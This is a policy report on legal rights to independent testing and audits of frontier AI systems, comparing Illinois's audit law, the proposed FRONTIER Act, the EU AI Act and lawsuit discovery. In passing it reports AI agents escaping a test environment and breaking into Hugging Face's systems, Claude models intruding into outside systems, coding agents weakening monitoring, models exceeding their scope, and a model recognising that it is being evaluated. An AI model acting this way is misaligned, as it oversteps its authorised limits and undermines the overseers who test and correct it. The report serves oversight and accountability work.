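# Rights to Independent Testing of Frontier AI Systems and the Conditions Placed on Them

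## What an independent audit is and what a right to one would mean

An independent audit of an AI system is a check on its developer's claims by someone the developer does not control. The claims that matter most come from frontier developers, the handful of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. These models increasingly work as agents. A user gives the model a goal and access to a computer, and the model runs commands, edits files and contacts other machines over many steps with little supervision. With most major releases, the developer publishes a report, usually called a system card, on how the model behaved in safety tests, but outsiders can rarely confirm what it contains. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,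 and calls for better independent oversight followed. Such oversight could take the form of a right to request testing, which would let someone other than the developer have a claim tested and would not let the developer simply refuse.

Suppose a developer says of a new model, "In realistic agent tasks, this model takes unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs." A run is one complete attempt at a task. An unauthorised action is anything the model does without permission from the person in charge, such as deleting files outside its project or logging in to a machine the user had ruled out. The developer's statement is a safety claim, which is a true or false statement about what a system does or about its safeguards.

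The example is invented, but real ones are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding-agent tasks. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour (conduct its developer did not intend) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement of the model also describes a new test, informed by the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

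### What a reader of the developer's report can check

Readers can check the arithmetic if the developer gives the counts. A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average has about a 95% chance of completing 50 runs without misbehaving, so a clean record over 50 runs is almost no evidence for the claim. Its chance of completing 3,000 runs without misbehaving is only about 5%. Supporting the claim at the usual 95% level therefore takes at least roughly 3,000 runs without a failure, assuming the runs are independent. The strength of OpenAI's 0% result likewise depends on how many cases were tested.

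The reader takes most of the rest on trust, beginning with the word "realistic". *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives rates of severe "monitor evasion", in which a coding agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, for two collections of transcripts. The rate was 1.9% of 4,990 sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset, and 0.0% of 3,671 transcripts from Transluce, an AI research nonprofit. Neither collection is obviously the "realistic" one, so a developer who sampled tasks like Transluce's could in good faith make a 1-in-1,000 claim about this behaviour that would be wrong by a factor of nineteen on SWE-chat.

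A count of flags is only as reliable as the method that raises them, and readers cannot see the runs that raised none. Mistakes in the set-up are also hard to spot from outside until the developer reports them. In late September, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. Comparing a system card with the previous one does not help much either, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change and that older scores are generally not directly comparable.

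The reader can test the product to some extent, but only once it is on sale and the model is already in use. Even then, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards around a commercial model can hide what the underlying model is capable of, and that limits on the number of queries may rule out statistically significant results. Such limits could prevent the reader from checking a claim about 1 run in 1,000.

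### Evaluations, audits and investigations

People use "audit" loosely for three activities that answer different questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful vocabulary, and defines evaluation broadly as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. Here the word has its narrower, more common sense of a test on the model itself. To evaluate the claim in the running example, an evaluator would give the model several thousand agent tasks and count the unauthorised actions.

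Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. It may include evaluations as well as interviews and reviews of documents and logs. Often the standard is the developer's own safety framework, the document that commits it to certain tests and safeguards. For example, OpenAI says that it now requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and that it paused workloads that did not comply with its new safeguards. An auditor checking compliance would ask for records showing which workloads were paused, when, and who made the decision. A developer can pass such an audit even if the 1-in-1,000 claim is false, because it may follow a framework that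 requires too little.

An investigation examines how something went wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which three researchers conducted over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Developers also investigate themselves. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cyber tests, and disclosed three in July 2026. In August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

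Investigating one unauthorised action provides little evidence about how often such actions occur. A single case is compatible with a claimed rate of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" runs, which allows almost a thousand cases in a million runs. But an investigation can reveal a cause, which may give reason to doubt that the developer's test tasks resembled the task that went wrong.

### How much the tester can see

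Access limits what any of these checks can establish. The standard terms for types of access come from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category for access to information about the model, as opposed to the model itself.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it adds on the running claim |
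|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | A count of unauthorised actions over many runs |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word | Signs of how near the model came to an action it did not take |
| White-box | The weights (the numbers that training produced), the activations (the values inside the network as it works), and the ability to retrain the model | A search for internal signs that the model recognises a test, or for behaviour that a little retraining brings out |
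| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, the developer's own results | How the developer chose the tasks and counted the failures |

Casper and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

The line between black-box and grey-box testing is not settled. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester would look first in this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues allow a black-box tester to read it, while Brundage and colleagues count that access as grey-box. Two reports could therefore describe the same test under different names, so it helps to check what the tester saw.

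How much access an audit needs is also disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Casper and colleagues say this minimum is not enough, because there are far too many possible inputs to try, standard test sets miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. These positions can both be right. The running example is a claim about what a model does, so counting its responses from outside can largely test the claim, unless someone suspects that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

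The time evaluators get matters as much as any of this. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension of access and find that it ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is a short time to test a claim that requires thousands of runs and a person to read the doubtful ones.

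### Four ways a test comes about

Whatever access the tester has, a test can come about in four ways, which differ in who decides that it happens and who sees the result.

Under a **right held by a requester**, a customer, a researcher or a person the system has harmed can ask for the test. If the right is unconditional, the test must be done on request. If it depends on a threshold showing, a court or regulator decides whether the requester has established what the law requires. The most developed example is American law on DNA testing after conviction. A prisoner asks a court to order the test, and must commonly show a reasonable probability that a favourable result would have changed the outcome. The requester sees the result, because the right would otherwise be of very little use, but the law might still forbid passing it on.

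**A scheduled duty on the developer**, set in advance by the legislature, requires every developer above a certain size to undergo testing each year or before each release, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens the auditors in such a system to accounting firms. The law also determines who reads the report. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. The weakness of this approach is its fixed schedule. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, so they would also require reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

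**A power held by an authority** lets an official body decide, case by case, whether an audit happens. It may act on a complaint, on a suspicion or at random. The authority sees the result, but the public sees only what the authority chooses or is obliged to release. Someone who doubts the 1-in-1,000 claim can write to the authority but cannot make it act. A government body can also test models without having the power to require testing. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release, but participation in outside assessment was voluntary when Brundage and colleagues surveyed it at the end of 2025.

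When a test depends on the developer's consent, the developer decides whether it happens and usually has a large say in how it is done. Brundage and colleagues found that access to non-public information typically rests on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Hugging Face investigation took place with the developer's consent. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document in which, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. They made the pledge voluntarily, so any tests that follow from it will also rest on consent, in a looser sense.

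In practice, the routes are combined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers American proposals from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry. A law could require a yearly audit but let the developer choose and pay the auditor, in which case the developer would regain through the contract much of the control the law had removed.

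### Done, good enough, published

Arguments about a right to testing often go wrong because "tested" can mean that a test took place, that it was good enough to settle the claim, or that people not involved in the test learned the result.

Astra shows that an outside evaluator can get access to a model, test it competently, and still be unable to say whether a claim about it is true. Apollo Research had early access to Astra and ran its tests. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being evaluated much more often than its predecessor's, and that Apollo concluded this limited what its tests could show. OpenAI has added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it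 is very difficult to ensure such results provide much information beyond the specific settings of the test. These limits do not mean that Astra is unsafe.

Publication can also fail when the rest of the audit succeeds. A tester might run 5,000 well-chosen tasks and find 20 unauthorised actions (four times the claimed rate), but be bound by contract to tell only the developer. The system card would then still contain a claim that the developer knew was false.

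A statute that guaranteed only a test would require very little, because a developer could comply by granting two days of black-box access under a confidentiality agreement. Anyone proposing a right to an audit has to specify what the tester may see, for how long, and who may read the findings.

### The positions

Supporters of a guaranteed right hold that people exposed to a frontier system should be able to have claims about its safety tested without the developer's permission and without first producing evidence that the claims are false. Supporters of a conditional right would order a test only after the requester shows that the result could change a decision. A third camp would leave testing to terms agreed with the developer. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's current version of this approach will create meaningful oversight. Sceptics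 think it is a mistake to rely on outside auditors at all while the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, a problem Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

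## Who can require a test of a frontier AI system today

No US statute currently requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Illinois has passed the first law that will, with audits starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would go further. California and the White House have voluntary arrangements for developers. The European Commission already has the legal power to test models itself. A party to a lawsuit can also ask a court for access to evidence, which might include a model.

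### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the third state law to place transparency and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The details below come from the engrossed text, the version its first chamber passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives the same start date, revenue threshold and maximum penalties for the law as signed.

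The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year, even if there has been no incident or request. The Act does not give the Attorney General or the responsible agency (the state's emergency management and homeland security office) the power to order an audit between the yearly ones. If a model broke into another company's systems just after an audit had finished, the next auditor might not examine the break-in for most of a year.

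The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The developer writes its own framework, which must address topics listed in the Act, such as how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, secures model weights and uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics. A developer that committed in its framework to outside testing of every new model would be bound by that commitment, because failing to follow its own framework carries a penalty. But an auditor would have little to check if the framework called for outside testing "where appropriate".

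The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An audit of compliance with the section could therefore extend to whether some published safety claims are true. Which claims it could cover depends largely on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. That definition clearly covers a developer's claim that its model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon, but not a claim that its coding agent rarely deletes the wrong files.

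The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings, but the Act does not stop a developer from hiring a different firm the next year because it disliked the last report. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to run tests on the model. An auditor might argue that the model is necessary material, but a developer could reply that documents and interviews are enough because the audit assesses compliance.

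The developer keeps the full report, but within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Those offices can also ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The drafters seem to have expected the state to hold a full report sometimes, because the Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from its freedom of information law, but the Act gives the state no express right to obtain one. The Attorney General might get it in other ways, such as through disclosure in a lawsuit.

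A developer that does not get an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers the share would be far smaller. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect these penalties. The Illinois General Assembly stated that the Act creates no private right of action, so a customer or an injured person could not sue to enforce the audit duty.

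Members of the public can report what the Act calls critical safety incidents. The agency and the Attorney General must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, and neither kind of report triggers a test. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have been hard to fit into this definition, since it began inside a cyber evaluation and no one is known to have been hurt.

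### California and New York

California has made rules for AI auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Its SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The Office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, starting on 1 January 2027. The law provides for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with suitable expertise that assess AI systems and models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a more elaborate version, in which a new state commission would have published a minimum standard and a more demanding one for auditors. Developers could still face market pressure if large customers or insurers began to ask for a verifier's report.

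California's and New York's frontier safety laws require disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises both. California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as Illinois and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar disclosure and reporting duties and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law includes an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins.

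Developers in these states therefore have to describe their safety work, and officials can compare the descriptions with what they learn from incidents and whistleblowers. That comparison might expose a false claim, but it does not replace independent testing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most demanding American proposal with a full text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. As introduced, the bill contains two kinds of checks, for developers of two sizes.

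The first is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, often in the same words. It would apply to developers of frontier models that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer would again choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor would again check compliance with the developer's own framework. But federal regulations would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the auditor by writing an empty one. The auditor's access would extend to personnel and systems as well as documents. And a developer that redacted a publication would have to send the unredacted version to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. (Another clause gives the Under Secretary access on request to a redacted audit report only, so the drafting is not entirely consistent.)

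The second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. They would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. Its task would be harder than an Illinois auditor's because it would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate as mitigating catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. No test could settle that alone, and two competent verifiers might well disagree. But a verifier could at least find a framework too weak even if the developer had kept every promise in it.

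The verifier would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months, and would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final ones after 90, unless the Secretary renewed them based on a new finding (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

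The bill would give the Under Secretary the power closest to a right to demand a test. At any time, the Under Secretary could require one of these very large developers to obtain an extra assessment, or require a licensed verifier to prepare one. The order could serve three purposes: to reproduce or validate earlier findings, to check whether the developer had made recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial change to a model. Under the first, the government could have a doubtful result checked without waiting for an accident. The third would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the federal definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model whether or not anyone is injured.

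Denying the verifier access would also cost a developer more than in Illinois, because the denial would itself be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules to protect trade secrets, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any material limits on what it saw. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General would get the unredacted report and the material behind it on request.

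The developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed organisations. The Under Secretary could license only organisations independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke a licence if, among other things, the organisation failed to flag that models it had verified fell short on catastrophic risk. The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

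Ordinary people would have about the same role as in Illinois. They could confidentially report a critical safety incident, and the Under Secretary "may" review what they send. They could read the redacted version of an assessment but not get the rest through a freedom of information request.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and in part to the Science Committee, the day it was introduced, and a September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan has begun to rework the text. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,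 Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the new Congress passed the July text that same month, developers would have until January 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit, disclosure or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and Trahan's office named the Illinois Act among the clause's targets. That version could therefore have displaced Illinois's audit duty for frontier developers, the only one in the country, before the first audit took place. Under Trahan's outline of 19 November, state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The outline would also expand independent verification and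 let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and Lau and colleagues mention new audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released a full text by late November, so it is unclear whether the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments would change.

### The White House Accord and other federal proposals

For now, the only federal commitment is an accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord allows for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". A signatory that refused an audit would break its promise and might suffer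 politically, but the accord provides no legal means of enforcement.

Other members of Congress have proposed different powers. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the government would not need to rely on an auditor hired by the developer. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, but it excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

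### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models themselves, acting through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

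Articles 90 to 92 set out the steps that can lead to a test. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the relevant facts. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to.

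Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from the developer. The panel can ask the Commission to do this on its behalf if it substantiates the request and the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model on either of two grounds after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The first is to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the Office has already requested information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert, although neither an alert nor a prior information request is required.

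The Commission, rather than the developer, chooses who conducts the evaluation. It can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times the highest single penalty in Illinois. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, and can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

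These articles therefore give the Commission most of the powers that an American official would get only if the FRONTIER Act passed, and more freedom to choose the tester. But the EU AI Act does not require the Commission to test any particular model or to publish the full results.

Developers can also follow a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to have qualified external evaluators test models with systemic risk. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to models already on the market, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and to publish the criteria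 they use to judge applications. Researchers can apply for this access, but the developer chooses among the applicants.

### Lawsuits

Private people and governments can also seek a test through a lawsuit. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, electronic information and physical things that the other side controls, and California's state courts have similar rules. A model's weights are electronic information, so the rule's wording gives a party a basis for asking to test a model, although a developer would probably contest how far the rule goes.

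A person who asks a court to order a test first needs a legal claim. Someone whose files an agent destroyed may have one, but someone who merely doubts a system card usually does not. The claimant will generally have to persuade the judge that the facts alleged, if true, would entitle them to a remedy. The test must also be relevant to the claim and proportionate to what is at stake. If the dispute is about a single deletion in March, a judge may see no need for 3,000 new runs on a model that the developer has since updated. Those runs would be much easier to justify if the claim were that the developer misled its customers about how often such deletions happen. The Illinois Act does not block such lawsuits, because it expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws.

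In a lawsuit, the side requesting a test can use its own expert, a right the Illinois Act does not give the state. But the court can issue a protective order that keeps the results from everyone outside the case, and the parties may settle before anyone runs a test. Governments can use the same process. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and as a party to that case it can seek evidence it cannot request under its own AI statutes.

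### Whether an outsider can require a test

The table compares the instruments that compel some kind of audit or test, or would if enacted.

| Instrument | What sets off the test | Who picks the tester | Which officials can get the full report | Maximum penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, from 2028 | The calendar, yearly | Developer | None expressly | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
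| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | The calendar, yearly | Developer | Under Secretary | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (bill) | A report at least every six months, or an order from the Under Secretary | Developer, from a licensed pool | Under Secretary and US Attorney General | $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | A decision by the AI Office | Commission | Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
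| Discovery in an American lawsuit | A party's request, which the court can limit | Usually the requesting party | Those the court allows | Court sanctions |

None of the audit laws or bills lets an affected person or an outside researcher require a test. Discovery is the only route that starts with a request from someone outside government, and it is open only to people who already have a lawsuit. It helps some people harmed by a system but does little for a researcher who has suffered no loss, even one with good evidence that a safety claim is false.

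The EU comes closest to giving such a researcher a hearing. Under Article 89, companies that build their products on someone else's model have a right to lodge a complaint that the model's developer has broken the Act. A researcher without that status can try to interest a member of the scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal alert. If the evidence concerned the invented claim of fewer than 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 runs, the panel could send an alert on that ground only if it suspected a risk at EU level, and a high rate of deleted files might not amount to one. Even if the panel sent an alert, the AI Office would not have to take further action.

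## The case for a guaranteed right to independent testing

A researcher with good evidence against a safety claim can only hope that an official acts on it. Supporters of a guaranteed right think this puts the burden on the wrong party, since the developer made the claim, holds most of the evidence about it and profits when people believe it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained at an October 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent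 safety audits*.

### Why supporters distrust testing by consent

Suppose two developers both claim that their models take unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. The first developer's internal results show a rate of 1 in 5,000, and the second's show 1 in 100. The first has good reason to invite an outside tester. The second would be better off refusing, offering a week when the tester needs a month, or steering the tester towards a better-behaved model. The public would then read one favourable report and not learn that the second developer's rate is ten times the limit it claimed.

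A developer that has never agreed to an audit can refuse testing by citing trade secrets or a tight schedule, and outsiders cannot tell whether the reason is genuine. Customers could still treat the refusal as a bad sign. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, but that only works on a company already under audit.

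Developers can also set conditions when they consent to testing. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. However, it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that it redacts only confidential information.

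Even an evaluator with a generous contract may be careful around a developer because it wants another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assemblymember who worked on the state's auditor laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

The argument that requiring developers' consent keeps the worst cases from being tested is stronger than the evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues found that participation in outside assessment was concentrated among a few developers, but nobody knows what the missing tests would have found. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most publicised agent break-ins of 2026, have also let outsiders examine some of those incidents. Supporters can reply that their case requires only that outsiders have no way to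 find out whether the developers who refuse are the dangerous ones.

Leaving independent testing to customer pressure would not protect bystanders, who have no business to take elsewhere if they dislike a developer's secrecy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, and Hugging Face did not have to buy anything from OpenAI for that to happen.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

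*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, is the fullest plan for the testing that supporters want. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checking of a developer's claims, systems and practices, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. By this definition, testing only the public product would not count as a frontier AI audit, however good the test was.

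Brundage and colleagues found no audits in the industry that met that standard at the end of 2025, only a growing field of narrower assessments. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Published reports often omitted the method, and sometimes the evaluator's name. The assessments were one-off, and few looked at how a company makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues worry in particular that a finding could be true of one model but misleading about the company. An auditor might correctly report that a flagship chatbot is well controlled while the company's engineers use an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards.

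They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an audit can support. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What a favourable result supports | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | The system has no glaring problems | Any deliberate concealment; a gap between documents and practice |
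| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some internal signals, samples of logs, full safety documents, staff interviews | The company tested as it said it did, and released the model that the auditor examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
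| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to deceive | Entirely new ways of cheating |

To test the 1-in-1,000 claim, an AAL-1 auditor could run 3,000 tasks and count the unauthorised actions, but would have to trust the company's statement that customers get the same model. An AAL-2 auditor would check that statement, and would also repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it had reported only the favourable results. An AAL-3 audit would also cover models that the company uses only internally. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

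Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that, with prompt investment, AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, AAL-3 perhaps by early 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps by late 2027. AAL-1, the level they considered achievable at the time, still relies heavily on the company's own statements, which is what supporters of a right to testing complain about. A statute that guaranteed an AAL-1 audit would improve on self-assessment but would not catch a developer that was lying.

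Their comparison with financial auditing suggests that confidentiality need not prevent an audit, since accountants routinely examine highly sensitive records under professional rules. But the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An AI auditor could hardly avoid that dependence, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Financial auditors also struggle with an "expectations gap", because the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud and the auditors promise much less. The AALs are partly meant to avoid that misunderstanding.

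Product testing is Brundage's favourite comparison in public. He told Kahn that anyone who buys a vacuum cleaner gets a battery that an independent laboratory has tested for fire safety. The analogy supports outside testing better than it supports a legal right to it. His own paper notes that companies can choose to pay laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories for certification, and do so when buyers avoid uncertified products. A battery also stays much the same after the test. Medicines are a better precedent for a legal requirement, since the United States made approval before sale mandatory only after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

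*Frontier AI Auditing* is cautious about making audits compulsory. Its main recommendations for speeding up adoption concern insurance and government purchasing, and Brundage told Kahn that customers, insurers and investors, as well as regulation, might push developers towards audits. So a reader could accept nearly everything in the paper and still prefer market pressure to a legal right.

### Three versions of the right

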